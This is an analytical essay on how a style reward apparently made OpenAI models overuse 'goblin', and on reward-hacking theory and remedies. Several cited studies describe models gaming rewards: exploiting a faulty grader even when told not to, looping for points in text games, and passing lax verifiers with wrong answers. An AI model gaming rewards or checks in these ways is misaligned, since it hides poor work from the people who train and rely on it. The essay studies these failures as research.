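The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not alarmed at the time, and the percentages are hard to interpret without a starting rate, since a rise from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses would also be 175%.

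A larger increase followed with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI compared the personalities and found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a non-Nerdy one. This showed that the habit did not affect all responses equally, but not that the reward caused it, since a prompt that asks for playful language might produce goblins by itself.

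OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. Among the rewards examined, the Nerdy reward stood out because it scored outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

This reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, so it was still unclear why goblins also appeared without the prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training in samples with and without it, and both rose by nearly the same relative proportion. For example, a fivefold increase could take mentions from 10 to 50 per thousand responses with the prompt and from 0.2 to 1 without it. The habit could therefore spread while remaining far more common under the Nerdy prompt.

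### Comparing scores with and without a word

For each task, the auditor calculates the suspect feature's uplift, which is the average reward of outputs that contain the feature minus the average reward of outputs that don't. This requires no access to the reward's internals.

Suppose a model writes 16 responses to each of three requests, and a style reward scores each response from 0 to 1. The numbers in brackets are counts of responses.

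| Request | Average score with "goblin" | Average score without | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a software bug | 0.80 (4) | 0.70 (12) | +0.10 |
| Plan a fantasy game | 0.90 (12) | 0.90 (4) | 0.00 |
| Summarise a tax rule | 0.45 (1) | 0.50 (15) | −0.05 |

If the auditor pooled all 48 responses, those with "goblin" would average 0.85 and the others 0.63. Most of that gap arises because responses to the fantasy request tend to both mention goblins and score high. Comparing responses to the same request removes this effect and leaves an average uplift of less than 0.02.

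OpenAI reports a positive uplift in 76.2% of datasets, but not the number of datasets or the size of the uplift. The smallest number of datasets that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 positive. If the words had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though it is more plausible if OpenAI audited many rewards and picked the one that stood out. Even a small uplift could have mattered. In methods such as GRPO, a tiny difference in reward can determine the update when the answers are otherwise tied, but OpenAI does not name its training method.

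A positive uplift also doesn't prove that the reward responds to the word itself, since responses with goblins may simply be funnier. An auditor can test this by comparing pairs of responses that differ only in the word. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, ran this test on a reward model, a neural network that learns to score responses from judgements about which of two is better. They had first trained a language model so that its good answers tended to contain "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the reward model learned from those rankings.

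On 1,000 pairs with similar content, the reward model scored the response containing "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, giving those responses an average of 5.84, compared with 5.23 for the others. In a similar test, its teacher, GPT-4.1, chose the response without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model had learned to favor the word because it often appeared in high-quality responses in the training data. Reinforcement learning on this reward raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19.4% to about 100%.

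Matched pairs can miss a problem too. Hahm and colleagues also tried outside reward models that did not give higher scores for the word "AI" itself. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses still made the word more frequent, because the model's better answers contained it. Comparing ordinary outputs, as OpenAI did, would detect this problem. Matched pairs show whether changing how the reward model scores the word would be enough to fix it.

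Making such pairs is difficult because a language model that rewrites a response usually changes more than the auditor asked for. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. Suppose a response with a goblin scores 0.80, a rewrite without the goblin scores 0.65, and a second rewrite that puts the goblin back scores 0.72. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the goblin adds 0.15. But rewriting alone lowered the score by 0.08, so *RATE* compares the two rewrites instead and estimates that the goblin adds 0.07.

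All these audits start with a suspected feature. OpenAI had one because staff and users noticed a conspicuous noun in ChatGPT's responses. A LessWrong essay, *the goblins are the paperclips*, argues that less visible leaks, such as a change in how often a model calls its tools, are probably more common. This is plausible, but the essay offers no measurements. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the search for suspected features by proposing explanations for a reward model's choices on 50 pairs of responses. It keeps an explanation as a possible bias only if the effect holds when the feature is changed in both directions and the reward model disagrees with human preference. The comparison with human preference matters for style because some people who choose a nerdy chatbot may like the goblins.

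### How GPT-5.5 inherited the habit

Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce them. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful responses, some of those contain goblins, the model mentions goblins more often, and its outputs become examples for further training. The examples teach the habit even if the original reward is off.

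A mild preference can grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs mention goblins, and the developer keeps the better-scoring half of all outputs as examples. If 75% of the goblin outputs are kept, goblins appear in 3% of the examples. A model that copies these examples faithfully starts the next round at 3%, and after five rounds in total the share is about 15%. These figures are illustrative, since OpenAI does not say how it selected its examples or how many rounds of reuse there were.

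OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered training data containing creature words.

GPT-5.5 had already started training before OpenAI found the cause. The model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction suppresses the tendency without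 removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users switch the instruction off.

### Two curves that rose together

The audit is good evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words. The evidence that the reward also caused goblins to appear without the Nerdy prompt is weaker, and OpenAI says only that it "suggests" transfer. Goblin rates rose in proportion with and without the prompt, but both increases could have a common cause, such as fine-tuning data full of goblins.

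A direct test of whether the Nerdy reward increased goblin mentions in responses without the Nerdy prompt would train two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without, and count the mentions in those responses. OpenAI reports no such experiment. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the Nerdy personality was gone, but this was bound to happen because two thirds of them came from that personality. GPT-5.5 doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI does not separate the effect of the model's fine-tuning data from the effect of any rewards the model received before the discovery.

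Figures from ChatGPT's users look different from the curves in training. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* takes these changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI's chart:

| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

A rise of 3,881% is nearly 40-fold, while the default personality's rise was less than twofold. (*OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while* (Kerns, 2026), an Android Authority article, gives the 40-fold rise as if it applied to ChatGPT as a whole.) The two sets of figures need not conflict, because one describes samples during training and the other released models in conversation with users. But they do show that the habit grew unevenly, and most in personalities that probably invite playful language. It may have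 spread to similar prompts, or those prompts may have brought out a tendency the model had everywhere.

Evidence from outside OpenAI supports the rise in goblin mentions better than it supports the cause. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, plotted creature words in its own traffic, where models had no instruction against goblins, and reported that the increase was real. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, written just before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena's finding but could not reproduce the habit. It asked several models short questions, ten times each. GPT-5.5 never answered "goblin" when asked for a creature starting with G, and never mentioned goblins when asked what it would discuss about fantasy and adventure. The article took this as evidence against reinforcement learning from human feedback as the cause. However, one-word answers leave no room for a metaphor, and if 1%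 of responses mention goblins, ten attempts have only about a 10% chance of producing one.

### When a habit stays with its prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the habit in small language models by supervised fine-tuning on responses that all mentioned goblins. They used the same system prompt throughout training, then tested the models under other prompts. Each figure is the percentage of responses that mention goblins, and the last two rows show results for models trained under persona prompts.

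| Training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| Under a persona prompt | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| First without a system prompt, then under a persona prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

When a model learned a habit only under a persona prompt, the habit almost never appeared elsewhere. If the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt, the same persona training made it spread widely. This fits OpenAI's loop, in which goblins may have entered the model's general behaviour through fine-tuning data, making them more likely to spread during later training under the Nerdy prompt. It also counts against the idea that a habit learned under one persona always spreads beyond it. The experiment used demonstrations instead of a reward, so it cannot show which of these happened in ChatGPT.

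A reward can also make a behavior spread well beyond the prompt used in training. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train a model to solve programming problems with a faulty grader, which accepted any solution that came with its own test function as long as the function ran without an error. The model exploited the grader in 49.8% of its responses under the training prompt, which described an expert programmer, and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. They cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that also found reward hacking persisting under prompts that forbid it. OpenAI disclosed a different fault, in which graders accidentally scored the models' reasoning, which the reward was not meant to cover. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines that disclosure.

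To stop a habit trained under one system prompt from spreading to others, Zhao and colleagues penalize any change during training in how the model responds without a system prompt, measured by KL divergence from the original model. In one test, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, the model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others. With the penalty, it mentioned them in 61.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

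In the programming experiment, the same kind of penalty kept most of the gain in accuracy and cut exploitation to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, even the training prompt, where the penalty did not apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model tried the exploit too rarely for reinforcement learning to discover and reinforce it. The same effect could be a drawback for a personality reward, because the developer wants the model to learn the playful style under the personality prompt. Zhao and colleagues did not test the penalty with a style reward.

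## How the cases compare, and what theory says about gaming a feature

The Nerdy reward is the last of eight cases of auxiliary reward, listed here by date.

| Case | Feature | Who chose it | Combination with the task reward | When it applied | Measured benefit | How agents gamed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, 1998 | Progress towards the goal | Designers | Added | Every step | None with this bonus | Rode in circles |
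| Table questions (MeRL), 2019 | Match with the question, program length | Designers; held-out questions set the weights | Gated | On stored successes | 0.6 to 0.8 points of accuracy | None reported |
| Four-legged robot, 2022 | Gait style and wear | Designers | Multiplied | Every step | On new terrain, lasted 88% of an episode, against 83% without style terms | None reported; a similar robot at first stood still to save energy |
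| Block play (RaIR), 2023 | Repeated spacing between blocks | Designers | No task reward during play | Before the task | Tower of three: 75% success, against 40% without it | Left finished rows untouched |
| Reasoning length (cosine reward), 2025 | Number of tokens | Designers | Separate curves for right and wrong answers | End of each answer | Steadier training, better test results | Repeated text on hard questions |
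| Household agent (Wang), 2026 | Accuracy of its predictions | Researcher | Added | Every step | None | Stayed where everything was predictable |
| Software agent (Lean4AgenticRL), 2026 | Completed stages, pointless commands | Designers and a language model | Added | When no attempts or at least 75% succeeded | 56.0% of issues solved; outcome reward alone ended near its starting level | Repeated commands when no rule forbade it |
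| Nerdy personality, 2026 | Judged playfulness | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Under one system prompt | None published | Mentioned goblins |

"None reported" is weak evidence of safety. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, did not count how many spurious programs MeRL still wrote.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call traits such as length and formatting "survivor features", because they survive when a complex preference is reduced to a single score. Training amplifies these traits because they are easier to produce than better work. Several theoretical results describe when this amplification does harm.

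### When two rewards never conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if a change of policy can raise the expected return under one and lower it under the other. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns, this means that there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

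Suppose a software agent gets a bonus of 0.5 for each run of the tests, up to three runs. It can deal with a bug in three ways:

| Behaviour | True reward | Test bonus | Share under the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: fixes the bug, testing before and after | 1 | 1.0 | 49% |
| Careless: makes a wrong change without testing | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Ritual: runs the tests three times and fixes nothing | 0 | 1.5 | 1% |

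The starting policy has an average true reward of 0.49 and an average bonus of 0.505. A policy that always performs the ritual has a true reward of 0 and a bonus of 1.5. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable. If the agent can adopt any policy, including stochastic ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

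The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst. Suppose both rewards agree on which policies those are. The agent can then reach any expected return in between by changing the coin's weight. Suppose also that a third policy has the same expected return as a coin with a 60% chance of the best policy under the true reward, but an 80% chance under the proxy. A coin with a 70% chance has a higher expected return than this policy under the true reward and a lower one under the proxy. To rule out such a coin, both rewards must place every policy at the same level between the worst and the best, so they must rank all policies identically.

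The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A feature of the whole trajectory qualifies if the state includes the history so far, as in LEARN, and attempts have a maximum length. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

This result does not hold for a finite list of policies. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms and always makes the same choice. A reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

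Potential-based rewards preserve the task reward's ranking of policies, including its ties. A feature that breaks those ties can be useful, but it changes the ranking, so by the theorem the combined reward is hackable with respect to the task reward. An underspecified task reward, however, is already hackable with respect to what the designer wants. For example, it ranks an agent that always succeeds by accident above one that follows the instruction and succeeds 90% of the time.

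Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. Hackability shows that a harmful change of policy exists, not that training will find it.

### Why a proxy helps first and harms later

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies how a policy changes during training on a proxy reward. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected return is a linear function of these frequencies. The possible frequencies form a shape with flat sides, and training moves the policy through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

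For the software agent, the possible policies form a triangle with one behaviour at each corner. From the starting policy, the bonus rises fastest if the ritual gains 4 percentage points and honest repair gains 1 for every 5 that careless behaviour loses. This continues until the careless share is zero, honest repair is at 59% and the ritual is at 41%. The policy is then on an edge of the triangle, where the bonus can rise further only if rituals replace honest repairs. The true reward therefore rises from 0.49 to 0.59 and then falls to 0, while the bonus rises throughout.

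A reward can be written as a vector with one entry per state and action, minus any part that no policy can affect. In general, the true reward rises at first if the angle between the two reward vectors is below 90 degrees and the starting policy has a nonzero probability of taking every action. Each time training reaches a boundary, its direction changes, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

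This leads to an early-stopping rule. The designer supplies an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle. Let $\eta_i$ be the occupancy measure after step $i$. Training stops at the first step for which

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert.$$

The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance. In the example, the proxy vector has length 1.08 and the angle is 79 degrees, so the threshold is 1.06. The gain is 1.08 on the first stretch but falls to 0.35 along the edge, which is below the threshold, so training stops with honest repair at 59%. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was below 19 degrees would let the agent continue to the ritual.

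Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Designers do not choose real features at random, so this figure is not an estimate for them. Early stopping prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee assumes a finite number of states and actions and a correct limit on the angle. The stopping point is the best in the worst case only if the gain per unit of distance also shrinks as training proceeds.

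### Proxies that work only near the starting policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They call a proxy hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

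One example is a simulated motorway where a few automated cars influence the traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when cars drive as people do. An agent trained to maximize average speed made its cars block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, but the cars on the ramps never arrived.

In the software example, the bonus has a correlation of $r = 0.96$ with the true reward under the starting policy, because rituals are so rare. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise policies that make rare behaviour common. Their objective is

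$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - c\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad c = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1 - r^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, $\mu$ is the occupancy measure scaled to add up to 1, and

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

For the software agent, $c \approx 0.149$. Always performing the ritual gives $\chi^2 = 1/0.01 - 1 = 99$, and always repairing honestly gives $1/0.49 - 1 \approx 1.04$.

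| Policy | Bonus | Penalty | Bonus minus penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.505 | 0 | 0.505 | 0.49 |
| Always ritual | 1.5 | 1.48 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Always honest | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1 |

The objective ranks these three policies correctly. The policy that maximises it repairs honestly about 94.5% of the time and performs the ritual 5.5% of the time, so the remedy limits gaming without eliminating it.

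According to the theorem behind this, a policy that scores higher on the objective than the base policy also earns more true reward. The theorem assumes that the policy only does things the base policy sometimes does, and that the designer knows $r$. It does not guarantee that a better policy exists.

Chatbot developers usually apply a KL penalty to the model's choice of action in each state. Over a long task, small changes in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step ended with blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising occupancy measures accounts for these later states. The table gives the true reward for three tasks, where higher is better. For the chatbot, a large reward model stands in for the true reward and a smaller one is the proxy.

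| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | Not run |

Both penalties prevented the collapse seen when optimising the proxy alone, but only the occupancy penalty improved on the base policy for glucose. For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent. These results use the best of several penalty strengths for each method, and choosing it requires the true reward, which a designer would not normally have.

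### What a verifier's errors hide

The theory above also applies to task rewards, and therefore to gates. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the probability that it accepts a response and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is then $p(1-q)$, but the expected reward in training depends only on $p$.

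Suppose $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while $q$ rises from 0.3 to 0.45. The reward has improved, but the probability of a correct response has fallen from 0.42 to 0.385. Moya and colleagues prove that correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1 - q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted responses are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because more responses pass.

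Accepted errors can reinforce themselves, because the more common they are, the more they contribute to the training update. In a simple simulation, correctness rose when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when 50% were wrong.

The training record cannot show whether the verifier is accepting wrong responses. Suppose the same verifier is used in two worlds, one where every accepted response is correct and one where a third of them are wrong. It gives the same rewards in both, so training proceeds identically, and an alarm based only on the training record goes off equally often. For the same reason, no method that uses only this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses.

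This result is compatible with the guarantees of Laidlaw and colleagues and of Karwowski and colleagues. Their remedies require knowing a correlation or an angle between the proxy and the true reward, which the designer cannot calculate from the proxy alone.

Moya and colleagues get the missing information by auditing some of the accepted responses to see whether they are correct. Their correction makes the wrong responses found in audits less likely. It also removes any part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, so a fall in accepted errors is matched by an equal rise in correct responses. The proof assumes a fixed verifier, exact and continuous updates, audits that cover every error the policy can make, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the pressure towards errors.

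The correction was tested on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% of all responses were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised the share of correct responses to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The result from auditing a quarter is more informative, because a designer who could audit everything could train on correctness directly. The model had already learned the shortcut from examples before this training, so the experiment does not show how often a model would discover it.

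### Whether the feature can rise without success, and whether a gate helps

In every case of gaming in the first table, the agent could raise the feature without doing the task. Wang's experiments give some direct evidence that this matters, since random rewards that the agent could not control did much less damage than the prediction reward. But a reward for accurate recall, which the agent could also raise without finishing the task, did not cause a collapse. Success was 44.3%, compared with 49.5% for the agent without an auxiliary reward.

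A model can game a reward even when honest behaviour would earn more. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of a boat race with no description of the goal. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth over one arrow, collecting the arrow's reward each time, and averaged 9.43. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24.07 under the same flawed reward.

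In the software example, a gate would remove the bonus for rituals entirely. Liu and colleagues provide the clearest experimental support for gating. Their 7-billion-parameter model became more accurate when only correct answers could earn the length reward. In Wang's experiments, the run that excluded groups in which every attempt failed did not collapse. Using larger groups, which are more likely to contain a success, did not prevent collapse. With the total number of attempts held constant, groups of 4, 8 and 16 collapsed at steps 85, 135 and 80.

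However, a gate is only as reliable as the task reward. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, a gate would have given an auxiliary reward to nearly every wrong answer. Repetitive text from Yoon and colleagues' model also passed a gate because it met the checked constraints.

### Bounds, variation and separate normalisation

A bound on the auxiliary reward limits how much it can change the best policy. If its total can differ by at most $b$ between two attempts, the policy $\pi$ that is best for the combined reward satisfies

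$$J_{\text{task}}(\pi) \ge J_{\text{task}}(\pi^*) - b,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the task alone. The bicycle's bonus had no such limit within an attempt, and neither did Gao and colleagues' summed step scores. Their repairs, which stopped extra steps from adding reward, stabilised training.

The total of Wang's prediction reward lay between −0.1 and 0.1, so $b = 0.2$, and the reward for success was 10. The best policy for the combined reward could therefore succeed at most 2 percentage points less often than the best policy for the task. The success rate still fell to zero, so bounding the total auxiliary reward helps against accumulation but does not protect training that rescales rewards, as GRPO does.

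A feature that stops varying once the agent has mastered it, such as the presence of required tags, stops affecting the advantages. Wang tested this with a reward for the agent's own stated confidence. The agent could easily raise this reward, but once it always stated high confidence, every step earned the same reward, and success stayed at 49.5%. The prediction reward also stopped varying, but only after the agent had collapsed. Wang therefore considers how much a feature varies the whole time it dominates the advantages. This rule explains all the collapses caused by auxiliary rewards in the study, but it wrongly predicted harm from the recall reward, which did not clearly reduce success in the larger test.

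The cases give conflicting evidence on whether to normalise each reward separately. Doing so generally helped Liu and colleagues' models, but Wang's household agents trained with a separately normalised prediction reward did worse than matching agents trained without that reward. The size of the auxiliary term does not explain why. It contributed about 0.07 to the advantages with separate normalisation, and about 0.10 without any division by the standard deviation, where it did no clear harm.

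One possible explanation is that separate normalisation helps when the designer wants the feature for its own sake, as with correct formatting, but not when the designer wants it only as a means to success, as with Wang's predictions. No experiment here compares both kinds of feature on the same task, so this explanation is untested.

### Withdrawal and checks from outside training

Karwowski and colleagues' theory supports withdrawing a proxy before it starts to do harm, and two experiments also support this. Hu and colleagues limited repeated citations by removing a reward when a held-out score stopped improving. Wang's household agent avoided collapse when the prediction reward ended before success began to fall. On a slower schedule, the reward's weight was still 0.068 when success started to fall, and success did not recover in the final 30 or so steps, when almost no prediction reward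 was left. Late withdrawal also failed to remove the goblins from GPT-5.5.

To decide when to withdraw an auxiliary reward, a designer needs a measure that shows when the feature stops helping. Moya and colleagues' proof gives the strongest reason to take that measure from outside the training reward. Çağatan and Zhao found a large gap between observed and hidden rewards in a game about watering tomatoes, where GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the reward it could observe and 3.41 on the hidden reward for what the designer wanted. The gap widened when they trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed rewards of such games.

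Held-out examples are not always an outside measure. MeRL's validation questions use the same underspecified reward as its training questions, whereas Helff and colleagues' renamed trains test something the original verifier missed. Even a good measure can lose its value if training adjusts to it, as may have happened with MeRL's validation mazes.
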